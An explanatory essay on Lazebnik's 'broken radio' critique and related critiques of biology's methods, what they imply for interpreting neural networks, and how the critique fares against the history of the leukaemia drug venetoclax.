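# The radio and microprocessor critiques of biology's methods, and what they mean for interpreting neural networks

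## Mechanistic explanation and the methods biology and interpretability share

According to the radio and microprocessor critiques, scientists can use biology's methods correctly, collect many true findings about a system, and still not know how it works. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists applying their usual techniques to a broken transistor radio. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran an actual test in the same spirit, applying standard neuroscience analyses to a simulated computer chip. Manufactured devices suit this purpose because engineers already know how they work, so anyone can check a method's results against the right answer. This independent knowledge is called ground truth, and nobody has it for a brain.

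The critiques also matter for artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image recognition. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and its practitioners borrow freely from biology. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study a sufficiently complex AI system much as life scientists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour into sub-functions, locating these in parts and experimenting on the parts. If the critics are right about these methods, interpretability research that follows this advice may have the same weaknesses.

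### What counts as an explanation

A mechanistic explanation describes how a system's parts, their activities and their organisation produce what the system does. Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking about mechanisms* (2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a looser definition that doesn't require regularity, since some mechanisms work only once. Under both definitions, a mechanistic explanation is of a particular thing the system does. For example, a clock has one mechanism for keeping time and another for striking the hour, and a part that matters to the first may be irrelevant to the second.

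In a pendulum clock, a falling weight drives a train of gears. A rocking piece of metal called the anchor catches the last wheel of the train and lets one tooth pass with each full swing of the pendulum. Because every swing takes the same time, the wheel advances at a steady rate, and the gears convert that rate into one turn of the minute hand per hour. Anyone who knows this can work out why a longer pendulum makes the clock run slow.

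A parts list for the same clock would give the number of gears, their diameters and their metal, perhaps sorted into families, but it wouldn't show which parts move which. A correlation wouldn't show this either. The ticking keeps perfect step with the minute hand, but the sound doesn't drive any part of the clock. A lesion means removing or disabling part of a brain, cell or chip to see what fails. If an investigator removes the clock's anchor, the hands race round until the weight reaches the floor. The investigator can then truthfully report that the anchor slows the hands, or "inhibits" them, without knowing how it does so.

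That last finding shows more than a correlation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) adopts a view from the philosophy of science on which one thing directly causes another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second. The anchor meets this condition, but the report leaves out the pendulum, whose even swing is the reason for having an anchor. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry counts words like "activate" and "inhibitor" among the filler terms that scientists use to stand in for activities they have yet to discover.

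A descriptive method catalogues parts, correlations or effects of damage without itself explaining how the system works. Its results may be indispensable to someone who later finds the mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a mechanistic explanation must convey some relevant detail about the inner causal structure, but completeness is a matter of degree, and how much is needed depends on the explanation's purpose. For example, an explanation can usually omit whether a machine's gears are brass or steel.

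### Marr's levels and four tests of understanding

The kind of question someone asks determines which details are relevant. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of a book on vision, David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one must understand any information-processing device, and applied them to a supermarket cash register.

- The computational level is the problem the device solves and the reason it is the right problem: the register adds, because we expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order and grouping of the goods leave the bill unchanged and that a refund cancels a purchase, and those rules together define addition.
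- The algorithmic level is the representation and the procedure, here decimal digits that the register adds from the right, carrying when a sum exceeds nine.
- The implementation level is the physical machinery, such as wires and transistors, that carries the procedure out.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the cash register with completely different hardware, and several algorithms can solve one problem. Findings about hardware are therefore not enough to determine the algorithm. Marr developed this scheme because he was disappointed with recordings from single neurons, which had been exciting in the 1960s but had then stalled. If someone found a "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, Marr argued that we would know it exists but not why it is there or how the brain builds it from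 simpler cells. He also remarked in passing that someone who probed single elements of an ordinary computer would be unlikely to work out what those elements were doing, which is close to the experiment that Jonas and Kording ran 35 years later.

The literature contains at least four tests of whether an investigator has understood a system. The first is prediction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. Lazebnik preferred repair, which tests whether the accumulated information can help us fix a broken system. Jonas and Kording add replacement, which requires describing a part's inputs, outputs and the transformation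 between them accurately enough that a synthetic part could replace it. The last test is rebuilding. Marr thought that if we really knew how the visual system detects a hand, we should be able to program a hand detector. Kästner and Crook list "recomposition", rebuilding a system from what one has learned about its functions, among the standard activities of mechanistic research.

Someone can pass one of these tests on a clock and fail another. Anyone who has watched the clock for a day can predict tomorrow's readings without opening the case, so it matters that the definition in *Open Problems* requires the prediction to draw on knowledge of mechanisms. A repairer can replace a snapped cord without knowing anything about pendulums. Someone can measure a gear and replace it perfectly without knowing what the gear train is for. A quartz clock shows the same time as a pendulum clock but works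 differently, so a successful rebuild may only establish how a system could work. The rebuild explains how the system actually works only if its internal workings also match the original's. A single pass on any of these tests is weak evidence, though it is stronger when somebody else chooses the faults or the inputs.

### Why nobody knows a network's algorithm

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function put together from many simple units, by loose analogy with nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed rule. In symbols,

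activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is the rule, which in many networks turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. With weights 3 and −1, inputs 1 and 2 and no constant, the sum is 1 and so is the activation; raise the second input to 4 and the sum falls to −1, so the unit outputs zero. The activation is simply the unit's output for the input at hand. Units sit in layers, each layer feeding the next, and a large network has billions of weights.

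A training program sets those weights automatically. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Language models are typically trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. According to Kästner and Crook, developers specify the number of layers and units, their connections, the rule f, the measure of error and the learning procedure. The division of labour among the units emerges during training, and developers do not usually anticipate it.

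In Marr's terms, developers know something about the top level, since they chose the training task, and everything about the bottom level, including every weight, but they don't know the middle level. Millière and Buckner warn against filling this gap with what they call the Re-description Fallacy, which is to say that a language model "just" predicts tokens or "just" multiplies matrices. Such statements only restate the top or bottom level. Even writing out the whole model as a single formula would not explain why it gave a particular answer. The gap appears in tiny networks as well. Sharkey and colleagues mention one that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the network used a procedure based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only after the network had learned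 it.

### The methods in pairs

Most of the techniques interpretability researchers use to find the missing level have a counterpart in biology. In their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) sort these techniques by whether the researcher only observes the network or intervenes in it. The distinction matters because observation alone can establish only correlations.

**Lesion and ablation.** Ablation is the equivalent of a lesion in an artificial network. The researcher sets a unit, a layer or some larger pattern of activity to zero or to its average value, then measures what the network can no longer do. Early work often disabled units at random to see how gradually performance declined, while targeted ablation disables a component that the researcher already suspects has a particular role. Researchers in both fields use these methods to test whether a given behaviour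 depends on a particular part.

**Tuning curves and feature labelling.** Neuroscientists describe a cell's tuning by plotting how strongly it fires against a property of the stimulus, such as brightness. Interpretability researchers collect the inputs that most strongly activate a component and label it by what those inputs have in common, increasingly using another AI model to do this. Both methods show what a part's activity correlates with, but not what it causes downstream. Sharkey and colleagues say that a good description should preferably cover both.

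The label is meant to name a feature, which is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents. The field has not agreed on a more formal definition. A feature rarely corresponds to one unit, because single units tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features in directions instead. If a layer has a thousand units, its activations at any moment are a list of a thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of more activity in some units and less in others.

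**Dimensionality reduction and sparse autoencoders.** When neuroscientists record from thousands of cells at once, they often summarise the recording as a mixture of a few underlying signals. Interpretability researchers have used the same techniques on networks, but these can never find more directions than the layer has units, and many researchers suspect that networks hold more features than that, in overlapping directions, which works so long as only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a response to this suspicion. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites a layer's activations as

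activations ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … ,

where the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary and the s's say how strongly each is present. Training pushes the sum to be accurate and almost all of the s's to be zero. The dictionary can be huge; one for OpenAI's GPT-4 had 16 million entries. Dimensionality reduction and sparse autoencoders both answer the question of what recurring patterns make up the activity.

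**Wiring diagrams and circuits.** A connectome is a complete map of which neurons connect to which, and biologists obtain one, where they can, by painstaking microscopy. Researchers studying an artificial network already have the full map, so their work is to find the circuits in it. A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out one task, such as completing a repeated phrase. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat the network as a graph G = (V, E), with units V and weighted connections E, and define a circuit as a subgraph made of some of those units and connections. Calling a subgraph a circuit therefore adds a claim that the wiring diagram doesn't contain, namely that these connections matter for the task.

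A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Kästner and Crook trace the technique to pattern analysis in neuroscience. A probe can show that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner illustrate the difference with block letters thrown into a pond. A sophisticated enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information.

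**Activation patching** copies activations from one run of a network into another to see which ones change the output. In Millière and Buckner's example, a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the researcher stores all its activations. The same sentence about Germany yields "Berlin". The researcher then runs the Germany sentence again, replacing one component's activations with those from the France run, and measures how far the output shifts from "Berlin" towards "Paris". Repeating this across components ranks them by how much they contribute to the difference between the two answers. The ranking depends on the chosen pair of sentences. A component that registers only that the sentence is about capitals will be in much the same state in both runs, so swapping its activations changes little, however much the model depends on it.

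## The thought experiment: biologists and a broken radio

Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the orderly process by which a cell kills itself. When he became an assistant professor, researchers were discovering new molecular components of the process almost weekly, and he feared nothing would be left to find by the time his laboratory opened. He told an experienced colleague, David Papermaster, who replied that every field he had watched over several decades had followed much the same course. Lazebnik begins his essay with that conversation.

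### How a field booms and stalls

In Papermaster's account, a field begins with a few people discussing, at leisure, a problem that looks esoteric to everyone else, such as whether cells can commit suicide (apoptosis). Then someone makes an unexpected observation, such as that a failure of apoptosis can contribute to cancer. Other scientists realise that they can study the process with tools they already have and that the work might lead to a drug, and the field quickly gains researchers and funding. Understanding grows at this stage, and researchers publish clear models that seem to explain nearly everything. Later the models fail, predictions that looked obvious turn out wrong, and most of the hoped-for drugs don't work, but researchers keep publishing. Lazebnik estimated that about 10,000 papers on apoptosis appeared each year, so many that reviewers were as confused as authors.

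Lazebnik summarized this as a paradox, "the more facts we learn the less we understand the process we study". He saw it even in work on single molecules. Biologists had published more than 23,000 papers on p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, yet its function seemed only to grow more mysterious. Another senior biologist, Joe Gall, reassured him that stagnation eventually ends. Nineteenth-century scientists had studied cell death and then forgotten it, but a century later biologists published some 60,000 studies of it in a decade. Lazebnik wanted to know whether anything could shorten the wait. Because the paradox appeared in so many fields, he suspected a general flaw in how biologists approach problems.

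The evidence for the paradox is thin, consisting of experienced scientists' recollections and some counts of papers. A protein may seem more mysterious because researchers have discovered how many things it does, in which case they understand it better than before and have only lost some false confidence. But Lazebnik also had an argument that didn't depend on the history. His high school mathematics teacher had recommended testing any approach on a problem with a known solution, and he chose a broken transistor radio that his wife had brought from Russia. It had about a hundred components, roughly as many as there are molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway, the chain of reactions that carries a message through a cell. Both convert a signal from one form into another. He assumed his imaginary biologists would know only that the box was supposed to play music.

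### What the biologists do

The biologists first get funding for a large supply of identical working radios to compare with the broken one. After working out how to open the case, they sort the contents by appearance into square metal objects, round colourful ones with two legs, round ones with three legs and so on. Because the colours vary, somebody tests whether changing them affects the music. A trained ear can barely hear a difference, but the result leads to many papers and a lively debate.

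The biologists get further by removing components one at a time. This is the lesion method, and geneticists call their version of it a knockout. The biologists also fire metal particles at the radios and examine the ones that malfunction, much as geneticists damage genes at random and look for organisms with defects. A lucky postdoc finds a wire whose loss stops the music completely and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component, or Src, which is also the name of a real gene. The wire matters because it is the only link between the rest of the radio and a long extendable object, which the biologists name the Most Important Component, or Mic. They then find that Mic has to be metal and that longer is better, which gives them an evolutionary explanation of why it extends.

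A graduate student elsewhere then finds that the radio also needs a graphite object, whose length makes little difference. She shows convincingly that the radio can play without Mic, and names her discovery the Really Important Component, or Ric. Evidence accumulates that some radios need Mic while others, apparently identical, need Ric. The two camps fight until a postdoc discovers a switch that determines which component the radio needs, and the switch becomes the Undoubtedly Most Important Component, or U-Mic.

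After this success, an army of biologists knocks out every remaining component. Others crush radios and record which components end up on the same fragment, as biochemists break open cells to see which proteins stick together. Others cut a component's connections one by one. Lazebnik compares this to alanine scanning, in which biologists replace a protein's building blocks, one at a time, with a small and fairly inert one. Eventually they have a complete catalogue of the components, the connections and the effects of removing components. Nobody asks until then whether the information helps to repair the radio.

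The biologists could repair some broken radios. If a component that is red in the working radios is black and smells of burnt paint in the broken one, replacing it will probably make the radio play again. Lazebnik thought such successes explain why drug companies are always asking for a "target", a single faulty molecule to blame for a disease. But if several adjustable components were out of tune, he compared the biologists' chances of fixing the radio to a monkey's chances of typing a poem by Burns, because the fault wouldn't show in the components' appearance or connections.

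### Two laboratories that are both right

Lazebnik doesn't identify Mic and Ric, but ordinary portable radios contain good candidates. Sony's specification for one model lists a telescopic antenna for FM and a ferrite bar antenna for AM. Ferrite is a dark magnetic ceramic that someone who doesn't know electronics could mistake for graphite. U-Mic would then be the switch between the two bands.

The table below works through this case. It is an illustration and doesn't come from Lazebnik. It assumes that each band has a station to receive and that a radio without the right antenna is silent.

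| Switch | Mic | Ric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM | present | present | music |
| FM | present | removed | music |
| FM | removed | present | silence |
| FM | removed | removed | silence |
| AM | present | present | music |
| AM | present | removed | silence |
| AM | removed | present | music |
| AM | removed | removed | silence |

In one line,

music = (FM and Mic) or (AM and Ric).

A laboratory whose radios are all set to FM sees only the first four rows. If it removes one component at a time, it finds that Mic is essential and Ric is dispensable. A laboratory whose radios are all set to AM finds the opposite. Their conclusions conflict because neither knew to record the position of the switch, not because either made an experimental error.

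Studying more radios can make the conclusions less accurate. Suppose a third laboratory pools radios, half of them set to each band. Removing Mic silences half of them, removing Ric silences half, and removing both silences all of them. The laboratory could conclude that each component supplies half of the music, although each radio depends on only one of them. Interpretability researchers run the same risk when they average the effect of an ablation over many inputs, because the input can determine which component matters, as the band switch does in a radio.

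A full table would prevent these mistakes, but one is rarely available. A radio with 100 components allows 100 single removals, 4,950 removals of two at once, and 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations in all. Even the eight rows above don't show that Mic and Ric catch radio waves. Someone who knew this could predict where the rule "longer is better" fails. An FM wave is about three metres long, and a simple rod antenna works best at roughly a quarter of the wavelength, so extending Mic much beyond 75 centimetres would stop helping.

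Lazebnik's biologists do find the switch, however, by the ordinary biological method of comparing radios that look alike but behave differently. This part of the story shows that removing one part at a time can mislead people for a while, but not that biologists need an engineer's language to resolve the confusion.

### A fault that leaves every part intact

The adjustable components are a harder case for the biologists. A radio selects a station with a coil and a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. When they are connected, current swings back and forth between them at a natural rate, rather as a pendulum does, and the pair responds most strongly to radio waves of the same frequency. That frequency is

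f = 1 / (2π√(LC)),

where L is the inductance of the coil (how strongly it opposes changes in current) and C is the capacitance (how much charge the capacitor holds per volt).

In another example, which isn't Lazebnik's, suppose the coil has an inductance of 200 microhenries and the capacitor has a capacitance of 127 picofarads. The formula then gives a frequency of about 1 megahertz, in the middle of the AM band. If the capacitance drifts up to 150 picofarads, the frequency falls to about 919 kilohertz. A portable radio's specification on ManualsOnline lists tuning steps of 9 or 10 kilohertz for this band, so the circuit is now eight or nine steps away from the station. A rise in capacitance of about 2 per cent would move it by one step.

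The biologists' catalogue doesn't help them find the fault, because the broken radio has the same coil and the same capacitor as the working ones, joined by the same wires. Removing the capacitor ruins reception in all of them. Only a measurement of capacitance or frequency would reveal the difference, and the biologists have no reason to make one.

Real radios do drift this way. According to Silicon Chip's *Aligning TRF & superhet radio front-ends* (2003), moisture gets into some older coils over the years and changes their inductance. Turning the dial would compensate if the radio had only one tuned circuit, but most have several that must agree with one another, and a technician sets some of them with small adjusters inside the case. A servicing guide on the site Gamma Electronics calls a calibrated signal generator a prime necessity and refers the reader to the instructions for the particular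 receiver. It also says that someone without a generator can do a rough job by turning the adjusters until the output is loudest. A biologist who thought of turning components instead of removing them could do the same if the radio still made some sound. Lazebnik's comparison to a monkey is therefore too pessimistic, because the biologist can hear whether each turn makes the output better or worse.

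### The missing language

An engineer, or even a trained repairman, would almost certainly fix the radio, and Lazebnik attributes the difference to language. Biologists draw diagrams with a favourite protein in the middle and two-way arrows to everything else. Their sentences are also imprecise. He gives as a typical example the claim that a balance between two groups of proteins "appears to control" whether a cell survives, and it is hard to think of a result that would clearly contradict it. Engineers draw circuit diagrams by fixed rules, so anyone trained in electronics will read a diagram the same way and can recognise a familiar group of components, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device. Circuit diagrams omit colour and shape but give the quantities that matter, including the capacitance of each capacitor, so an engineer can calculate from them what the radio should do.

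Lazebnik's reasoning was that people can keep track of only so many variables, so once a system has enough components, only a genius could understand it unaided. He argued that engineers get around this with a formal language that lets many people combine their work, while biologists try to do calculus with arithmetic and one more series of experiments. He acknowledged that his plea for biologists to adopt such a language was not new, since Ludwig von Bertalanffy had developed a general theory of systems, with organisms in mind, some 60 years earlier. The notations available to biologists in 2002 were either not quantitative or too new to judge, and he hoped that someone would produce one as easy for beginners as the programming language BASIC. *Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?* (Michael, 2025) traces later standard vocabularies for biological data to this plea.

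Lazebnik then considers biologists' reasons for doing without such a language. One is that cells are too complex for engineering methods. He answers that an approach that is inefficient on a simple radio is unlikely to do better on something more complicated. He adds that complexity partly reflects the observer's ignorance, since the inside of his radio would overwhelm an average biologist but an engineer would easily understand it. The first point is a good reason to doubt the biologists' methods, but it gives no reason to expect that the engineers' methods will work on cells. Lazebnik mentions aircraft that engineers design and test entirely on computers, but those engineers chose the components and decided how they would interact.

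Another objection is that cells are fundamentally different from anything engineers build. Lazebnik calls this the "urea syndrome", after scientists' shock two centuries ago when a chemist made urea from inorganic materials. They had thought only a living body could produce it. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, from the same year as Lazebnik's essay, bears on this objection. It describes a computer that repeatedly rewired ten transistors, keeping and recombining the better circuits, in search of one that would oscillate 25,000 times a second. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Although Layzell had built the apparatus and the researchers could draw on all of circuit theory, they found it difficult to explain how the oscillators worked. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent, and simulated copies of the circuits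 didn't oscillate at all. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna.

Schultz (2023), a former electrical engineer, comments in *mSphere of Influence* that the researchers resorted to unplugging things, much like Lazebnik's biologists, although they quickly found the parts of a radio once they realised they had one. Nothing in these circuits lies outside physics, so Lazebnik is right to reject any appeal to a vital force. But his opponents need only the weaker claim that engineers' descriptions work well on devices that engineers have kept tidy. Bird and Layzell explain that a designer splits a device into subsystems with separate jobs and insulates them from one another, whereas an evolutionary process exploits any physical effect that helps. Calcott (2015) thinks people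 overstate this contrast by comparing evolution with an idealised picture of engineering. Still, Schultz, who works in both engineering and biology, expects electronics to provide only a start and biology to need new language.

Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, makes the same objection on evolutionary grounds. He imagines aliens who build a perfect mathematical model of a smartphone but still can't explain why its keyboard begins with QWERTY. They learn the reason only by comparing phones from different countries and then finding old typewriters, which the layout came from. This is a fair point about origins, but it doesn't affect Lazebnik's test, because a technician can repair a phone without knowing the history of its keyboard. Kamoun's other argument is a bigger problem for Lazebnik. A programmer can write a new app while knowing very little about the phone's electronics,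 and Kamoun believes that biologists who edit genomes can change organisms in a similar way. If so, some kinds of control require much less understanding than Lazebnik supposed.

Lazebnik says that biologists ask, usually in private, why they should bother with formal languages when they can make a living from experimental skills that took years to learn. He answers that formal methods would make their research more productive and may become a basic part of biology sooner than experimenters expect.

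A more substantial objection is that biologists know too little about cells to analyse them as engineers would. Lazebnik replies that without a formal description they can't tell what they need to learn. Biochemists used to calculate how fast a process should run and then measure it, and a mismatch could lead them to an unknown enzyme. This is his best reply, and the tuned circuit supports it, since the formula for f makes L and C the obvious things to measure. But the formula is useful there because it is known to be true, and formal notation alone would not have shown anyone that they needed to measure capacitance.

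### What the repairman knows

The diagnosis as a whole has the same problem, because Lazebnik compares two groups of people who differ in several ways and credits the outcome to one of those differences. The repairman can read circuit notation, but he also knows the theory of what coils, capacitors and transistors do, and he usually has a diagram of the model he is repairing. Gamma Electronics' *Learning to Troubleshoot AM Transistor Radios* (1967) has him start with that diagram and divide the radio into five stages with separate jobs, from converting the incoming signal to driving the speaker. Frye, in *Radio Receiver Servicing*, advises injecting a test signal and tracing it to find the faulty stage before measuring voltages and checking components there. Biologists also stimulate a system at one point and record at another, but the repairman learns more from this procedure because he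 knows what each stage should deliver.

Lazebnik's essay provides an example of notation without the other ingredients. The circuit diagram printed in it belongs to a different radio. He had lost the diagram of his own, and he jokes that this is partly why it is still broken. In an anecdote reprinted on the site book excerptise, the young Richard Feynman paces while thinking about a noisy radio, then fixes it by reversing the order of its vacuum tubes. The story is weak evidence because Feynman tells it about himself, but in it he relies on an idea of how the set works, not on notation.

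Artificial neural networks are a stronger counterexample. Their developers have the sort of exact description that Lazebnik wanted for cells, but they still don't know what algorithm a network uses. A precise quantitative language may be necessary for understanding a large system, but it isn't sufficient. Lazebnik could answer that by "language" he meant everything engineers use in modelling, including the theory and the store of familiar modules. His claim would then be defensible but much less specific, since it would mean only that biologists should know about cells what engineers know about radios. The hosts of the podcast Unsupervised Thinking (2019) also questioned whether a formal language would be enough.

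Repairing the radio is also an imperfect test of understanding it. The imaginary biologists own a large stock of identical working radios, so they could move components from a good radio into the broken one, one at a time, until the music returned. They would find any single faulty component, even one that had only drifted out of tune, in at most a hundred swaps, and would understand the radio no better afterwards. This method fails when several components are at fault together, which is the situation Lazebnik specifies, but many real faults are simpler. Frye tells the repairer of a weak transistor set to check the battery first and then look for loose connections, and adds that one type of capacitor failed very often in the early sets. Lazebnik concedes that his biologists could fix a radio with a burnt component, and that he may have exaggerated how helpless purely experimental methods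 are. Because he invented the outcome, the thought experiment can illustrate how a complete catalogue of components might fall short, but it can't establish how often real catalogues do.

Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells the story for methods that Lazebnik left out, chiefly brain imaging and network analysis. His neuroscientists film a working computer with a heat camera and see that arithmetic warms part of the processor and opening files warms the disk. They then look for components whose activity rises and falls together, and conclude that the processor is a "hub" because it correlates with nearly everything. Even an idle computer shows a characteristic network, because it occasionally moves data between memory and disk, and this pattern predicts the computer's speed and memory capacity. The researchers also compare 25 normal machines with 25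 that have broken disk controllers. They find that the correlation between processor and controller is weaker in the broken machines, and use this to diagnose others. The tale goes beyond Lazebnik's radio in that the researchers predict and diagnose successfully while having no idea how a computer computes. Brown also proposes a different remedy from Lazebnik's. He asks for a shared theory of how the brain's elements produce behaviour, comparable to circuit theory in engineering, and for experimenters who know enough modelling to test it.

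## The record: what biology's methods achieved after the radio essay

Lazebnik's essay describes imaginary biologists, but its claims can be treated as predictions and checked against what real biologists have done since 2002. The main predictions are that searching for single targets will repair a burnt-out part but not several mistuned ones, and that biologists need a quantitative formal language to do better. Apoptosis is a fair test because it was Lazebnik's own field and he wrote before anyone knew how its drugs would turn out. His example of a vague sentence, about a "balance" between proteins, concerned the Bcl-2 family. Research on that family led to venetoclax, a leukaemia drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2016.

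### From a broken chromosome to a drug

In *The BCL-2 protein family*, Croce, Vaux and colleagues (2025) recount a history they took part in. In most cases of follicular lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells, chromosomes 14 and 18 have swapped pieces. Around 1980 most scientists believed such swaps were a by-product of cancer. In 1982 Carlo Croce's laboratory found that a swap in another lymphoma puts a known cancer gene, MYC, next to the genes for antibodies, where it becomes highly active. Croce guessed that other swaps involving antibody genes would lead to unknown cancer genes. His laboratory used the antibody gene on chromosome 14 to isolate the DNA attached to it, and in 1984–85 identified a new gene, BCL-2, from chromosome 18.

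The BCL-2 protein in lymphoma cells is identical to the one in normal cells, but the chromosome swap makes the cells produce too much of it. The fault resembles a radio component that is intact but out of tune, which Lazebnik thought the imagined biologists in his essay would miss. Biologists found the BCL-2 fault because the swap had visibly altered the chromosome.

Researchers expected BCL-2 to make cells multiply, as MYC does. David Vaux put it into mouse cells that depend on a growth factor, removed the growth factor and looked for growing colonies. He found none, but the cells with BCL-2 looked small and healthy, while those without it had shrivelled and died. He repeated the test with 18 clones of each type. By the fourth day all the ordinary clones were dead, but almost all the clones with BCL-2 still contained many healthy cells, which multiplied again when he restored the growth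 factor. So BCL-2 kept cells alive without making them grow. Extra BCL-2 alone caused lymphoma in only 5 to 10 per cent of mice in their first year, but the first three mice with both extra BCL-2 and extra MYC developed it within weeks. Experiments on one gene at a time would not reveal this interaction.

Vaux and Stuart Kim then put the human gene into a nematode worm. Exactly 131 of the worm's cells normally die as it develops, and the human gene reduced the number of cell corpses by about 65 per cent. Worms and people therefore had to share much of the machinery of cell death, and this realisation prompted the searches that found most of the machinery's other parts. The experiment supports Kamoun's case for comparing organisms.

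Biologists found that two proteins, BAX and BAK, kill a cell by making holes in the outer membrane of its mitochondria, the compartments that supply its energy. In a healthy cell, BCL-2 and its protective relatives bind BAX and BAK and restrain them. Under stress, the cell produces more of another group, the BH3-only proteins, which fit tightly into a groove on BCL-2 and its relatives and so release BAX and BAK. The "balance" in the sentence Lazebnik mocked was real, and biologists turned it into a specific mechanism by working out which proteins bind which, using almost no equations.

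They could then see that a drug should fill the groove as a BH3-only protein does. An earlier drug was instead meant to stop cells from making BCL-2. According to *Venetoclax in Acute Myeloid Leukemia*, this approach was not fully successful because the protein has a long half-life, so the existing supply outlasted the interruption. In 1996 a team at Abbott Laboratories under Stephen Fesik worked out the three-dimensional structure of a close relative, BCL-XL, and found the groove. A screen of the company's chemical library found no good candidates. The team then used nuclear magnetic resonance, which detects where a small molecule touches a protein, to find two weak binders that sat side by side in the groove. They joined the two and refined the result into a compound called ABT-737.

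ABT-737 didn't work when taken by mouth. A successor, navitoclax, did, but it reduced patients' platelets, the blood cells that form clots, because platelets need BCL-XL to survive. The team then determined the structure of BCL-2 with a similar compound bound to it, and used that structure to find a change that made the drug bind BCL-XL about a thousand times less strongly. The new compound, venetoclax, spared the platelets.

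### Which steps needed a quantitative model

The table sorts the steps in Croce and colleagues' account.

| Step | Method | Quantitative model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the gene | tracing a chromosome break | none |
| Finding what it does | adding it to cells without growth factor | none |
| Finding its partners | worms, knockout mice, binding experiments | none |
| Finding where a drug could bind | structure of BCL-XL | of one protein |
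| Designing ABT-737 and venetoclax | linking fragments, comparing structures | of a protein and a small molecule |
| Discovering the platelet problem | giving navitoclax to patients | none |

None of the work in the account relied on a quantitative model of the whole pathway, let alone the cell. The participants may have left out some modelling, but it evidently wasn't central to their work. Biologists found the gene, its function and its partners with roughly the methods the essay ridicules.

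The later steps give Lazebnik's argument more support. Structural chemistry is close to the formal language he asked for, because chemists draw molecules by fixed rules that all chemists can read, and they attach measured quantities such as binding strength. Without it, the biologists would have known what a drug had to do but would have had no way to make one. The formal language mattered a great deal here, but it described single parts, while Lazebnik wanted one for the circuit.

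### How well the repair works

The first trial of venetoclax, reported in *Targeting BCL2 with Venetoclax in Relapsed Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (2016), enrolled 116 patients, most of whom had already had several treatments. The cancer responded in 79 per cent of patients, and 20 per cent had a complete remission. But the drug sometimes killed cancer cells too fast. Dying cells release their contents into the blood, which made 3 of the first 56 patients ill, and one of them died. The investigators changed the schedule to raise the dose in weekly steps, and none of the next 60 patients had this illness. They adjusted the dose by watching its effect, much as a repairer without a signal generator adjusts a radio by ear.

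The FDA approved venetoclax on 11 April 2016 for previously treated patients whose leukaemia had lost part of chromosome 17, which worsens the prognosis. The agency's *Venetoclax (Venclexta) Tablets* reports that 80 per cent of the 106 patients in the supporting trial responded and 8 per cent had a complete remission. Neither trial had a comparison group, but a later one, MURANO, did. It randomly assigned 389 patients to the antibody rituximab with either venetoclax or an older chemotherapy drug. *Treatment Sequencing in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia in 2024* reports that patients went a median of 53.6 months without their disease getting worse with venetoclax, and 17 months with the older drug. After seven years, 69.6 per cent of the venetoclax group and 51 per cent of the other group were alive.

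Venetoclax is now an ordinary medicine. OncLive's *Generic Venetoclax Gains Final FDA Approval in CLL/SLL and Newly Diagnosed AML* (2026) reports that the FDA approved a generic version in November 2026 for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia and for some patients with newly diagnosed acute myeloid leukaemia. In this case, the search for drug targets has passed the test of repair.

But the repair often wears off. The leukaemia returns in most patients despite daily treatment, as Blombery, Anderson and colleagues (2019) note in *Acquisition of the recurrent Gly101Val mutation in BCL2 confers resistance to venetoclax*. They compared samples from 15 patients before treatment and after relapse. After relapse, seven had the same change to one building block of the BCL-2 protein, which none of them had before treatment. *BH3 Mimetics for the Treatment of B-Cell Malignancies* explains that the altered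 block pushes a neighbouring one into the pocket where the drug anchors. The drug then binds about 180 times less strongly.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If a drug is present at concentration c, the fraction of the protein it occupies is

fraction occupied = c / (c + K),

where K is the concentration at which it occupies half. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 100 times K for the normal protein. The drug then occupies 100/101 of it, or 99 per cent. With K 180 times larger, it occupies 100/280, about 36 per cent, and most of the BCL-2 is free to restrain BAX and BAK again. The real figures will differ, partly because the drug competes with the cell's own proteins for the groove. But this is the kind of explanation a radio repairman would give, with a known part, a known change and an effect that anyone can calculate.

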